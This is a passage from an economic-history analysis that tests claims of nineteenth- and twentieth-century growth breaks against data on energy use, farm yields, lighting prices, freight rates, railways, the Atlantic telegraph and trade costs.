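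The surge in farm productivity came about twenty years after the one in American industry. Pardey and Alston first considered whether public research spending explained it. They estimated the stock of useful farm knowledge from several decades of past spending, and found that its growth slowed steadily through the century. This could help explain the slowdown in productivity but not the surge. They found that the spread of a few major innovations matched the surge better. Tractors began replacing horses in the early 1900s and finished around the 1970s. Hybrid corn reached Iowa in the early 1930s and the whole country by the 1960s. Most American farmers took up synthetic fertilizer decades after its invention. Meanwhile, people left farming and the remaining farms grew larger. This change was largely complete by 1980 and could happen only once.

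### Where the discontinuity lies

The invention itself was a sharp break and belongs to the Second Industrial Revolution. Before 1909, nobody could make ammonia continuously from its elements, and by 1914 a factory was making it by the ton.

The supply of nitrogen remained small for more than thirty years after 1913, grew about 8 percent a year for nearly four decades after 1950, and then grew slowly. Crop yields in the United States followed a similar course. Pardey and Alston's records, which go back to the mid-nineteenth century, show unusually fast growth from the 1950s to the 1980s. This break was part of the mid-century boom, but it was not a singularity in the growth-break sense because the fast growth did not last. It did raise the food limit, probably to about twice what the farming methods of 1900 would have allowed on the same land.

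The change was also foreseeable. Crookes described both the problem and the solution fifteen years before the first plant opened, and Haber later said that the growing demand for food had been his main motive. But Crookes underestimated the scale. The 12 million tons of nitrate he asked for contain about 2 million tonnes of nitrogen, and by the late 1990s farmers were using more than forty times as much. His calculation covered only wheat, for 516 million bread-eaters, about a third of the people alive at the time. By the late 1990s, two thirds of the world's nitrogen fertilizer went to low-income countries, many of which he had left out.

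## How fast energy output grew

Nearly everything that changed between 1870 and 1973 ran on fuel, including ammonia production, which uses natural gas, so energy use is a useful check on the economic statistics. Energy is much easier to compare over a century than the value of a dollar, because a tonne of coal held about as much heat in 1970 as in 1870.

Long records cover primary energy, the energy in fuels and other natural sources before anyone turns it into electricity, motion or light. *World Energy Consumption* (Malanima 2022) estimates it for every year from 1820 to 2020, counting food, firewood and fodder for working animals as well as modern sources such as coal, oil, gas and hydroelectricity. The table gives totals in exajoules (EJ), amounts per person in gigajoules (GJ), and growth in percent a year since the previous date. A gigajoule is the heat in about 24 kilograms of oil,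 and an exajoule is a billion gigajoules.

| Year | Total, EJ | GJ per person | Growth of total | Growth per person | Growth of modern sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 16 | 16 | – | – | – |
| 1870 | 27 | 21 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| 1913 | 69 | 38 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| 1950 | 111 | 44 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 1973 | 282 | 72 | 4.1 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| 2019 | 678 | 88 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 2.1 |

Encyclopédie de l'énergie's *World energy consumption 1800-2000* has a series that goes back before 1820 and includes wood but not food or fodder. It rises from 13 EJ in 1800 to 25 EJ in 1870, also 1.0 percent a year.

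The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts world energy supply at just over 600 EJ in 2025, up 1.7 percent on 2024, or about 73 GJ per person for a population of some 8.2 billion. The per-person figure is lower than Malanima's 2019 figure mainly because the review counts only traded fuels and measures wind, solar and hydroelectric power by the electricity produced rather than the fuel that would be needed to produce it (Our World in Data, 2026).

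Energy output grew in a similar pattern to world product. In Maddison's estimates, world product grew almost exactly as fast as energy output from 1820 to 1913, and faster in every period after that.

### Wood, food and fodder

In 1820, firewood, food and fodder supplied 94 percent of the world's energy, and nobody recorded most of it. Malanima estimates fodder by converting oxen, mules and donkeys into an equivalent number of horses, based on their power, and allowing 23,000 kilocalories a day for each horse. Firewood is harder to estimate because its use varied widely from place to place. North Americans burned about 20 kilograms per person per day in 1820, eleven times as much as Western Europeans.

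Estimates of early growth depend heavily on these guesses. In Vaclav Smil's series, as Strata of the World's *Book* (2018) reports it, fuel use rose from 20 EJ in 1800 to 43 EJ in 1900. That is 0.8 percent a year, compared with 1.3 percent in the French encyclopedia's series. The two series nearly agree about 1900, so the difference comes almost entirely from their estimates of how much wood people burned in 1800. Malanima objects that Smil's estimate for 1820 implies more than four kilograms of wood per person per day, about twice Malanima's own world average. Victor Court's series starts so high that energy use per person grows by only 0.2 percent a year from 1820 to 1900, compared with 0.8 percent in Malanima's.

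If Smil or Court is right, growth in energy use sped up more sharply in the late nineteenth century than the table shows. But the growth rate of modern sources alone hardly rose, from 3.8 percent a year before 1870 to 4.3 percent after. Growth in the total sped up mainly because coal had become a larger share of it. In 1820, modern sources were 6 percent of the total, so growth of about 4 percent a year in those sources added only a quarter of a percentage point to total growth. By 1870 they were 25 percent, so similar growth added a full point.

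Hanson's sum of exponentials works the same way, with a fast-growing activity gradually taking over a slow-growing economy. In the French series, biomass falls below half of world energy in 1903, the same year the industrial term becomes the largest in Hanson's four-exponential fit. The match is probably partly luck, but it supports Hanson's idea that growth can speed up without any sudden change in what is growing.

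Working animals were also slow to disappear. Malanima estimates that they ate 40 percent more fodder worldwide in 1960 than in 1913.

### From fuel to useful work

Primary energy measures the energy put into machines rather than the useful output people care about. An early Newcomen steam engine turned less than 1 percent of the heat in its coal into motion. James Watt's engines converted a few percent, and the best large steam engines of 1900 about 20 percent. Steam turbines, which Charles Parsons introduced in 1884, became more efficient than steam engines before the First World War and reached about 40 percent in the 1960s. An electric motor turns around 90 percent of its electricity into motion, but the power station has already lost most of the energy in the fuel.

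In 1900, the average American power station turned less than 5 percent of its fuel's energy into electricity. The average rose to about 24 percent in 1950 and a third by the late 1960s, then hardly improved for decades. A kilogram of good coal contains about 8 kilowatt-hours of heat, so it yielded at most 0.4 kilowatt-hours of electricity in 1900, about 1.9 in 1950 and about 2.7 by the late 1960s. The electricity generated from a given amount of coal therefore grew by over 3 percent a year from 1900 to 1950. Primary energy statistics don't include this growth because they measure the energy in the fuel, not the electricity made from it.

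The physicist Robert Ayres and the economist Benjamin Warr tried to measure what comes out. Useful work, in their sense, is the energy that actually moves, heats or lights something:

useful work = sum over all uses of (energy put in × efficiency of that use)

The growth rate of useful work is roughly the growth rate of primary energy plus that of average efficiency. North American primary energy grew by 2.8 percent a year from 1900 to 1973, to about seven times its initial level. If average efficiency tripled over those years, useful work grew by about 4.3 percent a year, to about 22 times its initial level.

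In *Accounting for Growth* (2005), Ayres and Warr added useful work to capital and labor in a model of the American economy. The model reproduced output from 1900 to the mid-1970s with hardly any TFP growth, but output after that grew somewhat faster than the model predicted. When they used raw energy instead of useful work, most of the growth remained unexplained.

If they are right, the mid-century boom was largely a boom in useful work. But standard growth accounting would weight energy by its small share of business costs, and the result depends on giving it far more weight than that. Causation could also run the other way, since a richer country buys more machines and runs them more. Also, two series that both rise for 75 years will fit each other fairly well whatever the cause.

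Between 1920 and 1929, American manufacturers were rebuilding their factories around electric motors and output per hour was rising fast, yet North American primary energy per person rose by only about 1 percent. A search for a growth break in primary energy would therefore miss the American productivity surge. The same problem affects the world figures for 1913 to 1950, which probably understate the growth of useful work by more than those for any other period. Nobody can correct the world figures back to 1800 because, as Encyclopédie de l'énergie points out, records of how people used the energy exist only for some countries and recent years.

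### The price of light

In a 1996 study of lighting, Nordhaus priced light itself, whereas a standard price index follows the prices of what people buy to get it, such as candles, kerosene and electricity. He combined fuel prices with figures for how much light each kind of lamp gives per unit of energy to find the cost of 1,000 lumen-hours, roughly the light of one candle burning for 80 hours. For the oldest sources he made his own measurements, burning firewood and an ancient Roman oil lamp in front of a light meter.

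A candle gives about 0.1 lumens per watt. Edison's lamp of the early 1880s gave 2.6, the tungsten bulbs of 1920 about 12, and a compact fluorescent lamp of 1992 about 68. But early power stations lost most of the energy in their coal. Only 5 percent reached the lamp, so Edison's bulb gave about 0.13 lumens per watt of coal, hardly better than a candle. Electric light became cheap because lamps and power stations both kept improving for decades.

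Between 1800 and 1992, the price of 1,000 lumen-hours fell from about 40 cents to about a tenth of a cent, before adjusting for inflation. A conventional index of lighting prices rose three- to fivefold over the same period, so it overstated the growth in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600, or around 3.6 percent a year. To buy 1,000 lumen-hours, an average worker had to work more than five hours in 1800 and less than half a second in 1992.

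Lighting is an extreme case, and it was never a large part of most budgets. To estimate how much such errors might matter overall, Nordhaus divided consumption into goods that had changed little, a lot or beyond recognition, and guessed the error for each group. By standard figures, real wages rose 13-fold from 1800 to 1992, or 1.3 percent a year. His low estimate was 40-fold, or 1.9 percent a year, and his high estimate was 190-fold, or 2.8 percent a year. The high estimate is hard to believe because it implies that a year's typical wage in 1800 bought only what a worker in 1992 earned in two days, yet people in 1800 fed and clothed themselves.

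The study supports a singularity in the transformation sense, since cheap light changed what people could do after dark. It gives much less support for the other two senses. Gas and kerosene had already made light far cheaper before Edison, and fluorescent lamps kept lowering its price long after 1973, so a correct price index would raise measured growth throughout the two centuries instead of creating a break at one date.

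### Smil's claim about the decades before 1914

In *Creating the Twentieth Century* (2005), Smil argues that the years from 1867 to 1914 were the greatest technical discontinuity in history. In his view, inventors in those two generations created the basic technologies of the twentieth century, and most later advances improved or spread them. The 1880s stand out most because they produced the steam turbine, the transformer, the alternating-current motor and the first practical cars.

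Most of the machines that powered the mid-century boom date from Smil's period. At the height of the boom, steam turbines made most of the world's electricity, alternating-current motors drove its factories, and Otto's and Diesel's engines moved its cars, trucks and ships. The main exception was the gas turbine, which became practical in the 1930s and soon powered most large aircraft. The energy sources were mostly old too. In Malanima's figures, nuclear power supplied less than 1 percent of the world's energy in 1973, and nearly all the rest came from sources that people already used in 1913. Even in 2019, coal, oil, gas, wood, food and fodder supplied 86 percent. The sources are weaker evidence than the machines, however, because coal and wood were in use long before Smil's period.

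Smil's claim holds up well as a claim about invention, but it doesn't imply that energy use jumped. Coal output had been growing fast since long before 1867. It rose 100-fold between 1810 and 1910, while all fossil energy rose 14-fold during the twentieth century (Smil 2017, *Energy and Civilization*). Coal's tiny starting point explains part of that contrast, but there is no sign that the new machines immediately increased the energy supply.

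Past energy sources took many decades, or even a century, to become dominant, according to *How have the world's energy sources changed over the last two centuries?* (Ritchie, 2021). In 1913, oil supplied 3 percent of the world's energy and hydroelectricity 1 percent. Oil did not overtake coal until 1965, almost ninety years after Otto's engine.

### The Great Acceleration

Environmental scientists usually place the break around 1950. In 2004, Will Steffen and colleagues charted human activity, including population, fertilizer, dams and paper, and its effects on the planet. They saw "sharp changes in the slope" of every curve around the 1950s. Other researchers named this upturn the Great Acceleration in 2007, and it became a leading candidate for the start of the Anthropocene, a proposed geological epoch dominated by human influence.

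Nielsen (2018), in *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures*, fitted curves to an updated set of these series, including energy use, and found no such upturn. According to Nielsen, energy use grew hyperbolically until 1950, then more slowly, at a gradually declining rate. He found that all 19 human activities and impacts he listed slowed at some point, mostly in the second half of the century, and proposed the name "Great Deceleration".

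Eight of Nielsen's 19 series, including those for paper, tourism and fish catches, start in 1950 or later, so they can't show whether anything changed in 1950. He is right about this important weakness in the charts.

Nielsen's account of energy has the same problem as his fit to world output. The hyperbola would reach infinity in 1980, so energy use was bound to fall below it. It also fits the earlier record badly. On his curve, energy use grows by 1.2 percent a year from 1870 to 1913 and by 2.2 percent from 1913 to 1950. Malanima's figures show growth of 2.2 percent in the first period and 1.3 percent in the second. For the years after 1950, Nielsen replaces the hyperbola with a curve whose growth rate starts at 3.1 percent and slowly declines. Actual growth averaged 4.1 percent until 1973, so this curve fits neither the boom nor its end.

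In Malanima's series, the annual growth rate of energy output rose from 1.1 percent in the 1860s to 1.6, 1.8, 2.1 and then 2.8 percent in the following decades, up to the 1900s. It fell to between 1.1 and 1.8 percent for the next four decades, then jumped to 3.8 percent in the 1950s and reached 4.3 percent in the 1960s. Growth therefore accelerated greatly around 1950. But if the rate had kept gaining 0.4 points a decade, as it did before the First World War, it would have reached 4.8 percent by the 1950s. Those who see a Great Acceleration compare the boom with the decades just before it, and Nielsen compares it with a curve that was heading for infinity. Compared with the trend of 1860 to 1910, the boom was about what one would have expected.

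Growth in energy use then fell to 2.9 percent in the 1970s, 1.9 percent in the 1980s and 1.3 percent in the 1990s, so the boom was neither a growth break nor a blow-up.

### Why energy use per person stopped rising

In rich countries, energy use per person stopped growing almost exactly when the boom ended. The table shows energy use in gigajoules per person, calculated from Malanima's figures.

| Year | North America | Western Europe | World |
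|---|---|---|---|
| 1870 | 117 | 40 | 21 |
| 1913 | 210 | 76 | 38 |
| 1950 | 241 | 72 | 44 |
| 1973 | 373 | 148 | 72 |
| 2000 | 372 | 170 | 73 |
| 2019 | 349 | 157 | 88 |

Energy use per person in North America was no higher in 2000 than in 1973, and has been lower since. In Western Europe it rose slightly between 1973 and 2000, after doubling in the previous quarter-century. The world average was also flat until 2000, then rose mainly because Asia's average increased from 41 to 71 GJ.

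In *Where Is My Flying Car?* (2018), the nanotechnology researcher J. Storrs Hall describes a trend of about 7 percent annual growth in usable energy that goes back some 300 years to the first steam engines. He calls it the Henry Adams curve, after an American historian who wrote about the growth of coal output. He attributes 3 percentage points of the growth to population, 2 to efficiency and 2 to energy use per person. Energy use per person stopped growing in the 1970s, which Hall considers the great turning point of modern history. He blames regulation, especially of nuclear power, and a growing hostility to energy use itself. He also found that the predictions of mid-century science fiction that failed, such as flying cars, were mostly those that needed a lot of energy.

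North American energy use per person did level off, but it had not grown steadily before then. It grew by 1.1 percent a year from 1870 to 1973, not 2 percent, and most of that growth came before 1913 and after 1950. Hall's case looks stronger if wood is left out. In the French encyclopedia's figures, North America's energy from modern sources grew by about 6 percent a year from 1820 to 1970, which together with better efficiency is at least as fast as his curve. But growth slowed long before 1973, from 9.8 percent a year until 1870 to 6.7 percent from 1870 to 1910 and 2.4 percent from 1910 to 1950, before rising to 3.6 percent from 1950 to 1970.

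The usual reply to Hall is that rich countries kept getting more from each unit of energy. Oil became expensive in 1973, which gave people a reason to save it, and spending shifted towards services such as health care, which use less energy than making steel or cement. A typical new American refrigerator used about 1,800 kilowatt-hours a year in the early 1970s and about 500 by 2001, although it had become larger. On this view, the flat line shows only that people no longer needed more fuel to become richer.

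The income figures largely support this reply. From the 1950–1973 boom to 1973–2001, annual growth in North American energy use per person fell by two percentage points, from 1.9 percent to slightly below zero. Growth in American income per person fell by only 0.6 points, from 2.5 to 1.9 percent. Some of the apparent energy saving arose because Americans and Europeans began to import goods whose manufacture used energy elsewhere, but these imports would have had to be very large to explain the whole gap.

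Hall can answer that efficiency was also improving before 1973, when people used the gains to do more and the fuel supply was growing too. Some tasks, such as lifting a car into the air, also need a lot of energy however good the engineering is. This is a good argument that the slowdown closed off certain technologies, but it is less convincing about what caused the slowdown. Nuclear plants produce electricity, and American electricity use per person kept rising until the mid-2000s, so a shortage of nuclear power can't explain why total energy use per person levelled off thirty years earlier.

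## How far transport and communication costs fell

Shalizi's list of singular features in the long nineteenth century includes the disappearance of the old constraints of space and time. DeLong's *In-Take* (2018), a draft book chapter, dates much the same change to around 1870 and lists cheap transport and the telegraph among four things that changed then. Freight rates, prices in distant markets and the age of news when newspapers printed it can be used to test both claims and to compare these changes with those of the mid-century boom.

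### What a price gap measures

Wheat costs more where people import it than where farmers grow it. If the difference exceeds the cost of moving the wheat, merchants buy in the cheap market and sell in the dear one until the difference shrinks. The gap between two prices is therefore a measure of everything that stands between the two markets:

price in London − price in New York = freight + insurance + port charges + residual

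The residual covers whatever the known costs don't, such as merchants' profits and the extra margin they want for taking risks. In *Mind the Gap!*, Persson (2002) took weekly freight rates and the prices of the same type of American red wheat in both cities from newspapers, and estimated insurance and port charges from scattered archive records. The table sets the New York price at 100. The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.

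| | 1855–1858 | 1892–1900 |
|---|---|---|
| Price in New York | 100 | 100 |
| Freight | 9.9 | 7.6 |
| Insurance and port charges | 3.75 | 2.75 |
| Residual | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Price in London | 122.0 | 113.9 |

In the late 1850s, a merchant who bought £100 of wheat in New York could sell it in London for £122. Getting it there cost about £14, which left about £8. By the 1890s, £100 of wheat sold for £114 and left less than £4. The price gap between the two cities had narrowed by 8.1 percentage points. Cheaper freight accounts for 28 percent of that narrowing, and the drop in the amount left over accounts for about 60 percent. Persson attributes this drop to better news, which reduced merchants' risks and exposed them to more competition.

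Those figures cover only the Atlantic crossing. *Commodity Market Integration, 1500–2000* (Findlay and O'Rourke, 2003) reports that the wheat price gap between Chicago and Liverpool narrowed much more. Wheat cost 57.6 percent more in Liverpool than in Chicago in 1870, 17.8 percent more in 1895 and 15.6 percent more in 1913. These estimates come from O'Rourke's work with Jeffrey Williamson, which used prices collected by the economic historian Knick Harley.

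Cheaper freight cannot explain all of the narrowing in the gap between Chicago and English wheat prices. In 1868, carrying wheat from Chicago to Liverpool cost about 19 percent of its New York price, or a little over a fifth of its Chicago price, so even free transport would have closed less than half of a 58 percent gap. Persson suspects that some of the narrowing is an illusion, because Harley compared one Chicago grade with the average price of English wheat, and the prices of two grades in a single market can differ by 15 to 35 percent. If millers came to value the American grade more highly, the gap would shrink even if freight costs stayed the same.

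Price gaps also narrowed for goods other than wheat. Between 1870 and 1913, the gap for iron bars between Philadelphia and London fell from 75 to 21 percent. Between the early 1870s and 1913, the gap for cotton between Bombay and Liverpool fell from 57 to 20 percent. Prices converged well beyond the Atlantic, but not all at once. In 1895 bacon still cost 92 percent more in London than in Cincinnati, a gap hardly smaller than in 1870, but by 1913 the gap had fallen to 18 percent.

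### Ships and trains before 1914

Findlay and O'Rourke also give the cost of moving a quarter of wheat (eight bushels), using figures the British Board of Trade published in 1903.

| Route | 1868 | 1902 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago to New York, lake and rail | 6s 11d | 1s 11d | 72% |
| Chicago to New York, rail only | 10s 2d | 2s 11d | 71% |
| New York to Liverpool, steamer | 4s 7½d | 11½d | 79% |

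The ocean rate fell by a larger percentage, but the inland journey had cost more to begin with. On the cheaper route, 5 shillings of the 8s 8d saved came from the American side. Railways had similar effects elsewhere, cutting internal transport costs in India by about 80 percent.

The screw propeller, the compound engine, steel hulls, larger size and shorter stays in port all made steamships cheaper to run. The Suez Canal, which opened in November 1869, halved the distance from London to Bombay but was useless to sailing ships, which would have needed a tow for about a hundred miles. Before 1869, British shipyards had never built more steam tonnage than sail in a year. In 1870 they built more than twice as much steam tonnage as sail. This is one of the few sharp changes in these records that fall almost exactly on DeLong's date.

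Freight rates show no such jump. *Dry Bulk Shipping and the Evolution of Maritime Transport Costs, 1850-2020* (Jacks and Stuermer, 2021) has the longest consistent series, which uses 10,448 rates for coal, grain and other loose cargo. After inflation, the trend fell by 55 percent from 1850 to 1910, or about 1.3 percent a year. Douglass North's older index of American export routes fell by 41 percent from 1870 to 1910, which is also 1.3 percent a year. The two series differ, but together they suggest that rates fell no faster after 1870 than over the longer period. Harley's index of British rates starts to fall around 1840.

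Persson thinks even these estimates of the fall are too large. Measured against the price of wheat, the cost of shipping goods across the Atlantic fell by only 23 to 31 percent in the second half of the century, because wheat was getting cheaper too. A farmer is no better off when freight rates halve if the price of his grain halves too. Persson adds that rates were the lowest on record from 1902 to 1910, so the fall looks larger in any series that ends then. In data that run to 1936, he finds that freight rates kept returning to the same level relative to other prices.

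He is right about the interwar years. Jacks and Stuermer find that real rates rose by 62 percent between 1910 and 1950, which undid much of the earlier gain. But their series shows rates falling by 71 percent from 1950 to 2020, so they were not bound to keep returning to a fixed level.

### How much the railways mattered

Economists have estimated how much poorer the United States would have been in 1890 without railways. Their estimates range from under 3 percent of national output to more than a quarter.

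Robert Fogel gave the low answer in 1964. His "social saving" is the extra cost of moving the same goods by other means:

social saving = tons moved × (cost by water and wagon − cost by rail)

*Amplified Gains from Transportation Infrastructure Investments* (Hornbeck 2025) lists the rates that Fogel used. Moving a ton one mile cost 0.63 cents by rail, 0.49 cents by river and 23.1 cents by wagon, and transferring a ton from one mode of transport to another cost 50 cents. Rivers were cheaper than railways, so the main benefit of railways was replacing wagons.

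If a farm is 500 miles by rail from its market, rail freight costs $3.15 a ton. Without a railway, the farmer might haul the grain 20 miles by wagon to a river ($4.62), transfer it to a boat (50 cents), and ship it 600 miles by water ($2.94). That totals $8.06, so the railway saves about $5 a ton. If the river is 60 miles away, the wagon alone costs almost $14, and the farm may not be worth keeping. Fogel added up such extra costs, including the lost value of land that farmers would have abandoned, and estimated the total at 2.7 percent of output. He regarded this as an upper limit, because people who had to pay more would have shipped less.

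Donaldson and Hornbeck, in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, started from land prices instead. A new line in Ohio helps a farm in Iowa if it opens a cheaper route to buyers, so counting local track misses part of the effect. They calculated each county's "market access", which is roughly

market access = sum over all other counties of (population ÷ trade cost^θ)

Here θ determines how quickly trade falls as trade costs rise. Between 1870 and 1890, farmland values rose by about 11 percent in a county whose market access rose by 10 percent. Removing every railway in 1890 would have cut the value of American farmland by 64 percent. Because farmland earned only a small part of national income, the annual loss would have been 3.2 percent of output. Building more canals would have prevented only 13 percent of the loss.

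The high estimate comes from *Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024), which studies factories rather than farms. Fogel's method assumes that an extra dollar of labor and materials produces a dollar of goods, so nothing is lost when a factory shrinks and its workers go elsewhere. In the census records, however, the average county's manufacturers spent only about 80 cents on inputs for each dollar of revenue. If another 80 cents of inputs also brings in a dollar, society gains 20 cents each time a factory expands by that amount. Railways led factories to expand in many places, and neither freight bills nor land prices include that gain.

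| Estimate | Loss without railways in 1890, percent of output | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Fogel | 2.7 | Dearer transport and abandoned land |
| Donaldson and Hornbeck | 3.2 | Lower farmland values |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg, same population | 5.5, on top of Fogel's 2.7 | Production in less valuable places |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg, smaller population | 27 | Less production overall |

Most of the disagreement is therefore about what would have happened to everyone else's business. The last row also assumes that without railways fewer people would have come to the United States, until those who remained were as well off as they were with railways. That is reasonable for a country of immigrants but less so for the world, because the missing immigrants would have lived and worked somewhere else. The 27 percent estimate also depends on the 20-cent margin being a true gain to society, and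 it is too high if the margin partly covers costs that the census missed.

Even the largest estimate is a gain in the level of output, which would have added about 0.6 percentage points a year to American growth if spread over the fifty years to 1890. The fixed-population estimate, with Fogel's figure included, would have added less than 0.2. Hornbeck and Rotemberg also find that counties with better market access grew mainly by using more labor and materials, with little change in how much they produced from each unit. This helps explain how railways could matter a great deal while American TFP statistics for the late nineteenth century were unimpressive.

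### The Atlantic cable

Until 1866, news crossed the Atlantic no faster than a ship. A working telegraph cable opened on 28 July of that year, after four failed attempts. One of them, in 1858, produced a connection so slow and short-lived that a Boston newspaper asked whether it was a hoax.

Those failures are useful to economists because they meant nobody could time their business to the cable's success. Steinwender (2018), in *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, collected daily cotton prices in New York and Liverpool for the year before the cable and the year after, 604 working days in all. Both markets quoted the same grade of cotton, and their newspapers recorded when each piece of foreign news arrived and how old it was.

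| | Before the cable | After the cable |
|---|---|---|
| Average age of news from Liverpool, working days | 10.0 | 1.3 |
| Liverpool price minus New York price, pence per pound | 2.56 | 1.65 |
| Average daily exports, New York to Liverpool, bales | 460 | 632 |

The transatlantic telegraph cut the delay in news between Liverpool and New York to about a day rather than minutes, because operators had to relay each message at several stations. Still, the average price gap between the two cities fell by 35 percent and its variance by 93 percent. Before the cable, merchants had to guess what buyers in Liverpool would pay. LSE Business Review's *The trade impact of the transatlantic telegraph* (2018) describes a rise in Liverpool demand that had no effect in New York until a steamship brought the news on 9 October, when prices jumped and merchants shipped an unusually large quantity.

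The price gap still fell after Steinwender allowed for freight costs and the supply of cotton. These controls matter because the American Civil War had ended only three months before the data begin, and the cotton market's recovery could also have narrowed the gap. A better check uses the weather, which made some steamships slower than others. Even within the year before the cable, the price gap varied more when the latest news was older. It also varied more when the cable broke down.

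Steinwender puts the gain at 8 percent of the value of American cotton exports. About three quarters of it came from timing shipments better, and the rest from exporting more. This is a large gain for a change in communication alone. But cotton made up only a little over half of American exports, and exports were about 2.5 percent of American output in 1870, so the gain on cotton was worth around a tenth of one percent of output. Ejrnæs and Persson (2006), in *The Gains from Improved Market Efficiency*, found that faster news also brought wheat prices in Chicago and Liverpool closer to what trade costs justified, although Steinwender notes that their price data have a fifteen-year gap around the opening of the cable.

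At first hardly anyone could afford to use the transatlantic telegraph. A message of up to twenty words cost £20 in 1866. By 1888 the rate was a shilling a word, one twentieth as much. Telephone service between New York and London began in 1927, at $75 for three minutes. In a widely reproduced series, such a call cost about $245 in 1930, $53 in 1950, $32 in 1970 and $3.30 in 1990, all in 1990 prices. The price fell by about 7 percent a year between 1930 and 1950, under 3 percent between 1950 and 1970, during the mid-century boom, and 11 percent between 1970 and 1990, after the boom was over.

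### Roads, jets and containers

Within rich countries, the main change in transport during the boom was the spread of trucks and motorways. The United States began building its interstate highways in 1956. The economist John Fernald reported in 1999 that when the pace of road-building changed, productivity growth changed most in the industries that used the most vehicles. That is good evidence that roads caused some of the growth, since they should matter less to industries with few vehicles. Fernald concluded that the interstate network gave productivity a large boost in the 1950s and 1960s that a second network could not repeat, and that the end of this boost explained much of the American slowdown after 1973. He thus applied Gordon's argument about one-time gains to a single technology and supported it with a test.

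Jets began carrying passengers across the Atlantic in 1958 and cut the flight to around seven or eight hours. Apart from the supersonic Concorde, which few people could afford, airliners have hardly become faster since. But the price of air freight kept falling. Hummels (2007), in *Transportation Costs and International Trade in the Second Era of Globalization*, finds that it dropped by an order of magnitude. Nearly all of the tonnage traded between countries that do not border each other still goes by sea, according to Hummels (2009), but the share of trade by value that goes by air grew steadily from 1965 to 2000.

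The container is the most famous of the three, but Hummels finds that ocean shipping costs, as a share of the value of the goods, were not much lower in the 2000s than in the 1950s, even though containers made loading much cheaper. When Malcom McLean, an American trucking businessman, sent his first container ship from Newark to Houston in 1956, his company estimated that loading it cost about 16 cents a ton, compared with nearly $6 for loose cargo loaded by hand.

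He blames rising costs elsewhere, which largely cancelled the technical gains. Fuel is the clearest case, since oil prices rose steeply just as containers were spreading. Freight can also get cheaper without falling as a share of the value of the goods. If a shipment of radios falls in price from $100 to $50 and its freight from $10 to $5, freight is still 10 percent of the value, although the shipper pays half as much. Freight rates also leave out some of what containers saved by reducing theft, packing and the weeks spent waiting in port.

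The 71 percent fall that Jacks and Stuermer found does not contradict Hummels, because it measures freight rates relative to prices in general and covers bulk cargo, most of which never travels in containers. It is also weaker evidence about the boom than it seems, because rates in 1950 were 62 percent above their 1910 level. If they then fell at an even pace, they would have returned to that level only in the late 1970s, and bulk shipping would have been more expensive throughout the postwar boom than before the First World War.

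The container's effect looks larger in trade figures. The economists Daniel Bernhofen, Zouheir El-Sahli and Richard Kneller compared trade between countries before and after both had container ports, and compared goods that fit in containers with goods that don't. In a 2013 version of their study, trade between pairs of industrial countries rose more than fourfold within five years. Containers alone probably didn't cause all of that rise, since countries were likely to build container ports when they expected trade to grow. Containers also probably came too late to explain most of the productivity boom, which was mostly over when regular container service across the Atlantic began in 1966.

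### Trade costs in each era

Freight is only one of the costs of trading abroad. Others include tariffs, unfamiliar laws and languages, and the risk that exchange rates will move. Jacks, Meissner and Novy (2009), in *Trade Booms, Trade Busts, and Trade Costs*, estimated all of them together for 130 pairs of countries by working backwards from trade itself. If two countries buy little from each other compared with what they buy at home, something must be making foreign goods expensive. For two countries of equal size with equal trade in both directions, their formula reduces to

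trade cost = (sales at home ÷ sales abroad)^(1/(σ − 1)) − 1

where σ measures how readily buyers switch between home and foreign goods. Suppose σ is 8, and each country sells 100 at home for every 1 it sells to the other. The trade cost is then 100^(1/7) − 1, or 93 percent, as if there were a tariff of that size. If sales abroad double, the cost comes out at 75 percent. A fall of about a fifth in trade costs is therefore enough to double trade in this example.

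| Period | Change in average trade costs | Part of the change in trade that it explains |
|---|---|---|
| 1870–1913 | −33% | about 60% of the growth |
| 1921–1939 | +13% | all of the collapse |
| 1950–2000 | −16% | 31% of the growth |

The growth of output explains the rest. By these figures, trade costs fell by about 0.9 percent a year before the First World War and by only a third of a percent a year after 1950. Technology's contribution probably differed by even more, because of changes in tariffs. Germany and France had raised their duties on wheat to about a third of its price by the 1890s, so rising tariffs offset part of the savings from better transport. After 1950, tariffs fell a long way, which must account for part of the 16 percent fall in trade costs.

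The estimate for the earlier period is uncertain, however. Jacks, Meissner and Novy (2006), in *Trade Costs in the First Wave of Globalization*, put the fall in trade costs from 1870 to 1913 at only 10 to 15 percent and attribute 44 percent of the growth in trade to it. By that estimate, trade costs fell about as slowly before 1914 as after 1950. The method also treats output and trade costs as separate causes, although the railway studies suggest that cheaper transport itself raised output. A safer conclusion, which holds under either estimate, is that lower trade costs explain more of the earlier trade boom than of the later one.

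World trade began growing before either boom. According to Findlay and O'Rourke, exports rose from 1.0 percent of world output in 1820 to 4.6 percent in 1870 and 7.9 percent in 1913. They fell to 5.5 percent by 1950, then rose to 10.5 percent in 1973 and 17.2 percent in 1998. The share grew by about 3 percent a year before 1870 and by 1.3 percent a year from 1870 to 1913. It grew by nearly 3 percent a year during the mid-century boom, partly because trade was recovering from its earlier fall, and by 2 percent a year afterwards. A break around 1870 is as hard to find in these figures as in freight rates.

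### Delay and price

In 1866, the Atlantic cable cut the time news took to cross the ocean from ten days to just over one, and the change happened in a single day. Later inventions, including the internet, could save at most the remaining day or so. Jets brought a similar one-time saving for passengers. Delays can fall very suddenly, but such a fall cannot recur on the same route once the delay is close to zero.

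Transport and communication costs can keep falling as long as engineers keep finding improvements. The cost of a telephone call fell for sixty years, though unevenly. But cheaper transport can lower the price of existing goods only so far. In 1870, wheat cost 58 percent more in Liverpool than in Chicago, and by 1913 it cost 16 percent more. All the later progress in shipping, rail and trucking together could remove at most those last 16 points. To keep adding to growth at the same rate, cheaper transport and communication have to make new kinds of trade possible, as air freight did for goods that spoil or go out of fashion.

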